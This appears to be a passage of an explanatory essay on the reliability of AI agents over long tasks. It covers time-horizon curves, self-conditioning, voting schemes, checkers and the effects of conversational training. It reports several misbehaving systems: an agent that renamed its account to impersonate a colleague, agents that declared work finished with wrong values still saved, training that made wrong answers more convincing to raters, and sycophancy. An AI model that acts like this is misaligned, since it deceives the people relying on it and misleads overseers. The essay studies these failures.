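| 99.9% | 83 s | 20 s | 1 s |

The curves differ by a factor of about two at 80% success, where there are data, and about 80 at 99.9%, where there are hardly any. Hamilton gives the gap between the Weibull and logistic horizons at 99.9% as both tenfold and a hundredfold, so one of the labels must be wrong. The tenfold gap is probably the one at 99%. Ord gives a twentyfold gap at 99%. The table uses round numbers instead of fitted ones, and its gaps are sixfold at 99% and nineteenfold at 99.9%.

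The data are not enough to determine which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic for another seven. He estimated that telling them apart at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls time horizons at 99% success "deeply uncertain".

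METR's March study fitted about a dozen curves to Opus 4.6's results. Several of them, including the Weibull, predicted results on tasks left out of the fit about equally well. One of these assumed that a model has at least a 0.5% chance of failing even a trivial task, because people seem to slip about that often. That curve never reaches 99.9% success, however short the task, so it has no 99.9% horizon.

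The estimate depends as much on the slope as on the choice of curve. A slope of 0.6 is typical of models up to early 2025, but the two horizons METR published for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of only 0.41. At that slope, a 50% horizon of 16 hours corresponds to a 99% horizon of about 25 seconds, even shorter than the Weibull figure.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because errors in the human timings flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of four. If a task labelled as ten minutes really takes forty, a failure on it is counted as a failure on an easier task.

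Both curves give implausibly short 99% horizons when applied to people. The professionals METR hired had a 50% horizon of an hour and a half. With a shape of 0.37, the Weibull curve puts their 99% horizon at 0.06 seconds. The logistic curve, with the slope of 0.39 fitted to people, puts it at about a second and a half. Skilled programmers can surely do longer tasks than that 99 times in 100. Many of their failures on METR's tasks presumably came from unfamiliar work or from giving up, and a curve that treats these as a general tendency to fail will predict far too many failures on trivial tasks. Some of the models' very short 99% horizons may have the same cause.

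A horizon of a few minutes is also hard to estimate precisely. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, estimated from the data how task difficulty rises with the time a human needs. They found that for AI models, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks of 5 and 14 minutes are therefore almost equally hard, so a small change in a model's ability could move its 99% horizon from 5 minutes to 14, or back.

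### Longer tasks may simply be harder

Ord's model treats a long task as many short ones in a row. Jacob Hilton offers a different explanation in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*: a longer task is more likely to contain one especially hard part. In his simplified version, the task draws a number of random difficulties in proportion to its length, and the model draws random numbers in proportion to its ability. The model succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Its chance of success is then

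p = h/(h + t)

This is METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.69 per doubling, and it puts the 99% horizon at 1/99 of the 50% horizon. From METR's 2025 data, Hilton obtained slopes of 0.49 to 0.78 for the models. Most were a little below the predicted 0.69, which is the effect noisy timings would have.

Hilton acknowledged that his version ignores failures on the easier parts of a task, and said that Ord's ignores recovery from small errors. Ord replied that a better model would have the agent face a series of challenges of varying difficulty. Both thought that longer tasks probably involve both more subtasks and harder ones.

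Repeated runs support Hilton's emphasis on difficulty. METR looked at a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes the agent's 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The agent always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have passed all of eight runs on only 0.4% of tasks. The actual share, called pass^8, must have been at least a third.

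Across models, repeated runs of the same task usually either all pass or all fail. This was true of 83% of the sets of repeated runs. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that it would be true of about 60% if the runs were independent and success depended only on the model and the task's length.

Splitting work into shorter pieces and checking each one helps when an agent fails because small slips accumulate. If the agent fails because it can't do one part of the work, splitting won't make that part easier, and a person has to do it instead. A 99% horizon doesn't distinguish between these two causes, so a company that gives an agent only five-minute tasks could still see the same failure every day.

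A horizon also doesn't account for the number of tasks. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. For the same reason, processing 10,000 invoices is 10,000 short tasks, each with its own chance of failing.

Results on software tasks may not carry over to invoices. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of economically valuable work. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than by an automatic test.

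### Whether the nines follow the same trend

METR expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%, which had almost identical doubling times of 212 and 213 days in the 2025 data. This expectation is sound if the shape of the curve stays the same as models improve, because every horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and has the same doubling time. Hamilton's finding that the shape doesn't depend on model size also supports the expectation.

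The doubling time is also more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the timings could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Even if all horizons grow at the same rate, the 99% horizon reaches any given length much later than the 50% horizon. Ord put the delay at about four years in 2025, when horizons were doubling every seven months. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, which shortens the delay but leaves it dependent on the curve:

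| Curve | Delay from 50% to 99% | Further delay to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 2 years | 13 months |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 2.6 years | 15 months |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 3.4 years | 22 months |

These delays assume that the four-month pace continues and that the shape of the curve doesn't change. METR's figures give some reason to doubt the second assumption. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold, from 59 minutes to 12 hours, but the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold, from 15 minutes to about 70. As a share of the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon fell from about a quarter to about a tenth.

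Some of that may come from the method, since METR changed its tasks and corrected its curve fitting between the two measurements. The logistic curve is also very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks, which make the whole curve shallower. METR tested this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

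It makes sense for METR to look for a curve that gives those failures less weight when it estimates a 50% horizon. But for a company that wants 99% or 99.9% reliability, they are the most relevant results in the data, as long as the tasks aren't broken.

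## Experiments on long chains of simple steps

METR's time horizons don't show whether an agent failed because of a small slip or because it couldn't do one part of the task. Some researchers have therefore given models long tasks made only of steps that look easy, so that the difficulty comes mainly from the number of steps.

### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, because the words arrive in order and the dictionary stays in the model's context.

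The researchers tested two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and told them to answer without showing any working. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. If half of the runs fail by turn 15, average accuracy is about 95.5% per turn, so the model must have become less accurate as it went on.

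In separate tests, models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers. Their accuracy slowly fell when they had to keep a running total of numbers they were given directly, and fell further when they also had to look the numbers up. A company that tests each of an agent's skills separately may therefore overestimate how reliable the agent's steps will be in a real run.

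### Self-conditioning

The decline had two likely causes. A long conversation might be harder for a model to process, whatever it contains, or the model might make more mistakes because it can see its own earlier ones, an effect called self-conditioning.

To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

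Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, which is evidence of self-conditioning. Very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, lost almost no accuracy over 100 turns of correct history, but planted errors still made them less accurate.

A likely explanation is that language models first learn to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a list of wrong totals is another wrong total. LeCun's defenders predicted this sort of drift, and it does occur in models that answer without reasoning.

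The loss of accuracy with length lowers the chance of a flawless run, but self-conditioning does not, because it starts only after a mistake. It matters most in workflows that depend on the agent repairing its own errors.

Models that reason before they answer did not show self-conditioning. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models toward correct results instead of plausible continuations, or that the models may have benefited from working out each turn afresh, because the software deleted their earlier reasoning. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, so it isn't clear evidence that a particular kind of training removes self-conditioning.

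Simpler remedies were less effective. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step didn't remove the effect. Asking them to recheck the previous total helped at first, but the extra text soon filled the space available for the conversation. Rechecking hardly helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes in the process. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked well, but only because the latest total contains everything needed for the next turn, whereas an agent handling a complaint may still need the customer's first message.

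Self-conditioning may also occur in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed agent runs and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of household tasks described in text. These estimates are rough, since an agent that keeps repeating a failed action may simply have found no alternative.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested how a model responds to a single wrong number in its history. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed a ledger of 400 records without reasoning, numbering each record as it went. In 20 undisturbed runs, it numbered all 8,000 records correctly. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by ten, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each new message began with the correct count, the model returned to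 that count within two steps in all 20 runs.

Adding a block of irrelevant text to the messages before each record made the count go wrong in every run. So did adding a list of the codes the model had already seen, which was meant to help it spot duplicates. The experiment covers one small model, but a company can easily act on the result by having ordinary code keep the totals and give them to the model at each step.

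### How many steps fit in one answer

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single answer while still getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six. Reasoning models did far better. The last two columns of this table are calculations that assume independent errors at a constant rate:

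| Model (2025) | Steps at 80% success | Implied step reliability | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% | 19 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% | 5 |

GPT-5 had about four nines of reliability per step on this task. That is impressive for a language model, but by the same calculation it could add only nine numbers with 99.9% reliability. A spreadsheet adds thousands of numbers without an error, which is a good reason to give such steps to code.

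Developers have since replaced all of these models, but newer ones still do worse on longer chains in at least one kind of work. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes that play out over several stages. With 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the latter working through Anthropic's coding tool, each scored roughly a fifth of what they scored on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool, so the surrounding software made a large difference. These stages are much harder than adding numbers, however, so some of the decline may come from difficulty rather than length.

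### A million moves without an error

A weaker model can complete a far longer chain of steps than leading models working alone if software catches its mistakes at each step. Meyerson and colleagues showed this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had usually failed beyond five or six disks. The researchers' system, MAKER, completed all the moves for 20 disks without an error, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that isn't trained to reason at length.

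MAKER has three parts:

- **One move per call.** Each call to the model contains the rules, the procedure to follow, the previous move and the current positions of the disks. The model returns one move and the new positions. It never sees the rest of the history, so neither a long conversation nor a record of old mistakes can affect it.
- **Voting.** The system asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. For the full puzzle, k was 3.
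- **Discarding suspicious replies.** If a reply is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, the system throws it away and asks again.

To calculate the effect of voting, suppose each vote is right with probability p, votes are independent, and all wrong votes agree on the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, there were w + k right ones. Each such sequence of votes has probability pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ.

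Now swap every right vote in that sequence for a wrong one, and the reverse. The wrong answer wins the new sequence, which has probability (1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏpʷ. Dividing the second probability by the first gives ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ, whatever w is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has a mirror image of this kind, so the wrong answer's total chance of winning is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times the right answer's. The two chances add up to 1, so the right answer wins with probability

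1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a flawless run. If a single vote is wrong 1% of the time, the results are:

| Lead required (k) | Errors per step after voting | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

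Raising k by one adds about two nines to the reliability of each step, the same number a single vote has, and requires about one more call per step. Going from k = 3 to k = 4 therefore increases the cost of the run by about a third but raises its chance of success from one in three to 99%. GPT-4.1 mini made an error in roughly one of every 1,000 short replies, so three votes were enough.

Reliable voting also made the small model the cheaper choice. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that a million calls to any of several pricier reasoning models would have cost more in total, even if those models had never made a mistake.

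The success was a single run. By the rule of three, a million correct moves in a row suggest that the system errs on fewer than about one move in 350,000. One completed puzzle is much weaker evidence of how often the system would solve a whole puzzle, since a system that solved only 5% of puzzles would still have a one-in-20 chance of solving the first. The votes provide better evidence because they mostly followed the formula's predictions, with the number of undecided moves falling exponentially after the third vote.

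### Stubborn errors

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and for MAKER they nearly were. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move went wrong both times. The full puzzle had a few exceptions. One move needed 18 votes before the right answer won, because the model kept mistaking the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

Discarding malformed replies helped keep such repeated errors rare. Meyerson and colleagues compared this with the more common practice of using a program to repair the format, and counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there should have been no more than one or two such moves in the whole puzzle. There were many more when the system accepted very long replies, especially when it also repaired malformed ones, although the average error rate hardly changed.

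A malformed reply is often a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong, and repairing the format means a doubtful answer still counts as a vote. An accounts agent that returns an invoice total in the wrong format may also have misread the invoice, so asking again is safer than repairing the reply.

### Why voting helped one study and not the other

Sinha and colleagues also tried voting, which barely helped. On each turn, they took many answers from Gemma3 12B without letting it reason, and used the most common one. They generated as much text this way as the model would have written by reasoning step by step, but reasoning gave much better results.

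Two differences from MAKER probably explain this. The Gemma3 votes all came from the same growing conversation, which included any wrong answer that had won an earlier vote, so they were likely to go wrong together. The model also had to do the lookup and addition without writing out any steps. When given two words per turn, it usually failed, and voting doesn't help when a model's most common answer is wrong. MAKER's votes each started from a short, clean description of one move, and the model could work through it before answering.

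A vote that covers many steps is right much less often than a vote on a single step, because errors compound across the steps. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of reaching a given reliability grows exponentially with the number of steps per vote. For the invoice process, this favors voting on the tax code and the amount separately over running the whole process several times and comparing the results.

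Voting on single steps still fails if the model consistently gets one of them wrong. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied MAKER's kind of voting to another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of coloured pieces have to swap places by sliding and jumping. With 11 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes 143 moves. Voting raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14% to 76%, but it stopped working when there were more pieces.

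The model was almost perfect on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. On those few, it usually chose the right move but wrote down the new position wrongly, leaving out one piece from a long row of identical ones. Taking more votes on these moves made the wrong answer more likely to win. If a vote is right 40% of the time, the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning at k = 3 and less than 2% at k = 10. The method had worked for a million moves but failed on this puzzle of fewer than 200 because the puzzle's hardest steps were harder.

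Pushkin and Abbé got past this with a method called LEAD. When the votes on a move differ, the model plays out eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. The system then votes again using the longer attempts' answers for the disputed move. A model that always gets a move wrong when it starts there sometimes gets it right when it starts one move earlier. With 13 pieces on each side, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles this way, although it used nearly five times as much text as simple voting. The method can still fail if all the initial votes agree on a wrong answer, because the system then accepts it without running the longer attempts.

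The same limit would apply to invoices. If the agent does each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, voting with k = 2 would cut the day's wrong invoices from 1,821 to about 20. But suppose a tenth of the errors recur on every vote, such as a smudged digit that the model always misreads the same way. Those errors affect one step in 1,000 and leave about 198 wrong invoices a day, however many votes the company pays for.

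### Voting in a chain of tool calls

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, ran a test closer to the way agents work. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, use a standard method called MD5 to turn a text into a fixed-length code. This took 196 tool calls, and the model had to carry four large numbers from each round to the next, with a single wrong digit at any point making the result wrong.

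Of the 34 runs on one hosting service that produced an answer, 21 (62%) were correct, which corresponds to a success rate of about 99.75% per call. Another 71 runs on that service produced no answer because the model stopped early, the model got stuck in a loop, or the researchers abandoned a development run. Counting all of these as failures would lower the success rate to 20%. For unattended work, a run that stops without an answer is at least easier to notice than one that gives a wrong answer.

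In a harder version, other copies of the model also did the arithmetic, and the system took the majority of three answers. Voting removed most arithmetic mistakes, but the model in charge still sometimes passed on a wrong number, and voting didn't cover that step. Several runs also skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation, so a vote between whole runs could easily have settled on that mistake.

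Pai and Xian found that the success rate collapsed when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning. Moving the same text into the model's visible replies didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Reasoning models did well without their earlier reasoning in the running-sum experiment, but Pai and Xian's result shows that deleting it isn't a general cure for self-conditioning. The hosting service also mattered, so a company can't assume that a model will be equally reliable on another supplier's servers. On a second service, the same model produced only two answers in 73 runs, and both were wrong.

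### Using different models

If one model keeps making the same mistake, a company might ask a different one. Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard moves in their puzzle mostly differed between models, which suggests that combining votes from several models could help.

Different models agree more when the work depends on knowledge or judgement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging the three models' forecasts reduces the variance of the error by about 15% if their errors are equally large, compared with 67% if the errors were also independent.

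Better models may make this problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened more often when the models were individually accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. A company that picks the two best models to check each other may therefore find their errors less independent than it expected.

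Evidence from outside the models is more useful than additional answers from them. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses a model to combine several runs of the same task and instructs it to "count evidence, not trajectories". One run in which a tool returned a clear result should outweigh several that reached a different answer by reasoning.

### Checkers that pass wrong answers

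An alternative to voting is to have the agent retry until a checker accepts its answer. With a perfect checker, the agent only has to succeed once within k attempts, so pass@k measures its reliability. Real checkers sometimes accept wrong answers, which limits how much retrying can improve reliability.

Suppose each attempt is right with probability p. The checker accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. If the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the accepted answer is right with probability

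pa/(pa + (1 − p)b).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. For a checker that accepts every right answer, the limits are:

| Attempts that are right | Checker passes 10% of wrong answers | Passes 1% | Passes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 91.7% | 99.1% |

Each additional nine in the rate at which the checker catches wrong answers adds roughly one nine to the reliability of the result. If an agent gets a hard task right 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts is right (pass@50) is 99.5%. But if the checker accepts a tenth of wrong answers, the answer it accepts is right only about half the time.

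Retries can do harm on cases that the agent always gets wrong. A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers, independently each time, has a 65% chance of accepting at least one within ten attempts. Without retries, the checker would reject most of these cases and a clerk could handle them, but repeated attempts can turn them into silent failures. A company should therefore allow only a few retries before passing the case to a person.

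The formula also treats the checker's mistakes as independent of the agent's. If both misread an invoice in the same way, the checker may approve the wrong amount on the first attempt. The models that Advani tested as checkers were poor at recognising false claims of success, partly because they tended to accept confidently worded claims.

Agents also ignore evidence they already have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on that evidence. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the underlying error.

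These figures cover only failed runs, so they can't show how often agents catch their mistakes in time. Claude, a language model, also did the classification. Even so, the results suggest that better use of existing evidence could prevent some failures. Wang and colleagues recommend an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored.

### Mistakes that remain outside the model

Correcting the text fixes a mistake in the puzzles or the running sum. But an agent at work also changes databases, accounts and other people's inboxes, and correcting the text does not undo those changes.

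Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some files. Instead, it changed the name of the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for an answer. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would not have restored the account's name. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restarted agent would have followed again.

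Self-conditioning might suggest that software should delete an agent's mistakes from its history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped agents in 319 situations where a wrong value had already been saved, changed the history in different ways, and let two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, take over. They measured what share of the next few values ended up correct.

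When the history falsely showed that the agent had saved the right value, this share fell from 50% to 44%. When the mistake stayed in the history and an added note gave the correct value, the share rose to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. The two edits differed in several ways besides honesty, including who appeared to have written them, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. But removing the mistake from the history isn't enough when the database is still wrong.

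Confirmation messages can be misleading too. The situations came from a larger set of runs, which included 1,074 reports by the agent that it was finished. In 393 of those cases, a wrong value remained in the system, and the agent had received a message confirming that the value was saved. The messages were accurate, since the system had saved what the agent sent, but they didn't show whether the value was right.

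Voting avoids this problem if it happens before the action. MAKER decides each move by vote before making it, and an accounts agent could decide the payee and the amount the same way before it sends money. Those answers are easy to compare because two votes either match or they don't. Votes on a letter to a customer are much harder to count, because two good letters may have hardly a sentence in common.

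Someone also has to know the order of the steps in advance. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the procedure for the Towers of Hanoi and acknowledge that planning is a separate problem. In a preliminary experiment, they let the models decide by vote how to divide up multiplication problems. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones. But multiplication has one right answer, whereas an agent that handles complaints may have to decide what the next step should be before anyone can vote on whether it was done correctly.

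## Experiments on what training for conversation does to reliability

Researchers can test whether training for conversation makes a model less reliable by training copies of the same model in different ways and comparing their errors. Few studies have done this. Many others test only finished assistants, so they can show that assistants have a fault but not that conversational training caused it.

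### Pleasing the reader

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, to sound warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer tone without changing the content, and trained the models on the result. They then asked each original model and its warm copy the same questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

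The warm copies made more errors on all four tests, by 7.4 percentage points on average. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, above the average in its own analysis.) The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that it was probably London. Agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy.

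Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold copies did about as well as the originals, and one did better, so retraining alone doesn't explain the warm copies' errors. Except for the smallest model, the warm copies kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

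On average, training for warmth produced a 60% relative increase in the error rate. That is a loss of about 0.2 nines, because log₁₀(1.6) is about 0.2. If the same increase applied to every step of the invoice process at 99.9% reliability, the number of wrong invoices would rise from 198 a day to about 315. The company would notice that, but 0.2 nines is small compared with the several nines that current agents lack. The effect may also be weaker in this kind of work, since an invoice agent can look up an order instead of relying on what someone tells it.

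The experiment used example replies rather than preference training, and it started with models that were already assistants. It therefore shows the effect of making an assistant warmer, not the effect of turning a base model into an assistant.

Preference training can have a similar effect without anyone aiming for warmth, because raters can reward only what looks right to them. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used preference training on models that answered hard reading questions and wrote programs, and gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. After the training, people approved more answers, but the models weren't right more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The training had made wrong answers more convincing, so more of the models' failures were silent.

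People also seem to like being agreed with. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, and that participants rated the sycophantic replies as better. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because it flattered users. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

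### Guessing instead of abstaining

An agent that works alone needs to recognise when it doesn't know something and pass the case on. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who choose the model with the highest score will tend to choose one that guesses.

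Suppose that a wrong answer instead loses L points. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − L(1 − p):

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 point | Lose 3 points | Lose 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
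| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Answering is better than abstaining when p is above L/(1 + L), which is 50%, 75% and 90% for the three penalties.

A company faces the same choice when it decides whether an agent should act alone. If a review costs $2 and each wrong invoice costs $2,000, the agent should act alone only when it is more than 99.9% sure, which corresponds to a penalty of 999 points. Developers who select a model on tests without penalties are not rewarding this caution.

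*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, examined ten popular tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. The 2026 version gives an example in which such scoring favors the model that makes more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

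Kalai and colleagues then tested a simple remedy on four newer models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and compared its two answers. If they disagreed, it abstained. The error rates in this table follow from the published scores and could be off by a percentage point:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
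| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed most of the errors for three of the four models, but it lowered the accuracy of all four, and accuracy is what the usual grading measures. Between a third and two-thirds of the errors remained because the check couldn't catch a mistake that a model made both times. Correlated errors limit voting in the same way.

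Without the check, telling the models that a wrong answer would lose one point raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. So models can adjust their caution when they know the penalty, but they didn't adjust it enough. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. Even a nine-point penalty requires only 90% confidence, or one nine, to make answering worthwhile.

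The incentive to guess has little to do with conversation, since a program that grades mathematics answers as right or wrong creates the same incentive as a multiple-choice exam. Preference training may add to it. The review *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones and that reward models learn this bias. But raters can also reward honesty, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference training reduces false statements. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that false statements aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain.

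Hedging is a poor substitute for abstaining. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge, so a company that had a clerk check only the hedged answers would miss most of the errors. Models hedged more often when they were wrong, but 40% of their unhedged answers were still wrong. As a signal of which answers were wrong, hedging had a discrimination score of only 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing.

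### Preference training and calibration

The best-known evidence that preference training harms calibration comes from results OpenAI published in 2023 for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The average gap between the probabilities the model gave to the options and its actual success rates grew from less than one percentage point before post-training to about seven afterwards.

Later training hadn't necessarily destroyed the information. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that a single temperature adjustment largely restored the calibration of a model with preference training. In 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues found that the confidence such models stated in words was often better calibrated than their probabilities. A company that uses an agent usually sees only the stated confidence, which Rabanser and colleagues found to be much better calibrated in newer models.

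Worse calibration also doesn't always mean more errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated base model must make some false statements about facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people its training data rarely mentions. As a rough guide, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always said "I don't know" in these cases would be less well calibrated in this technical sense but more reliable.

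Training on checkable tasks can also harm calibration, even though no human rater is involved. Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training of this kind, which rewards only right answers, with a version that also asks the model for its confidence, q. The reward in the second version is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that number. If a model has a 50% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 when it claims to be certain and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, the highest it can get, when it reports 50%. Ordinary training made calibration worse, while the new reward improved it without reducing accuracy.

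### Relying on the user to correct course

In a conversation, a wrong guess about what the user wants does little harm, because the user can object. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when models receive a task gradually. They split the complete instructions for each of 600 tasks into pieces. For example, a user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and later says how many snowballs Jay can make in an hour and how many melt.

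They gave 15 models the original instruction at once, all the pieces together in one list, or one piece per message from a simulated user. Each model did every version ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. These are the scores of GPT-4.1, one of the best models in the study, on the four kinds of task that have a definite right answer:

| Task | Original instruction | Pieces in one list | One piece per message |
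|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |

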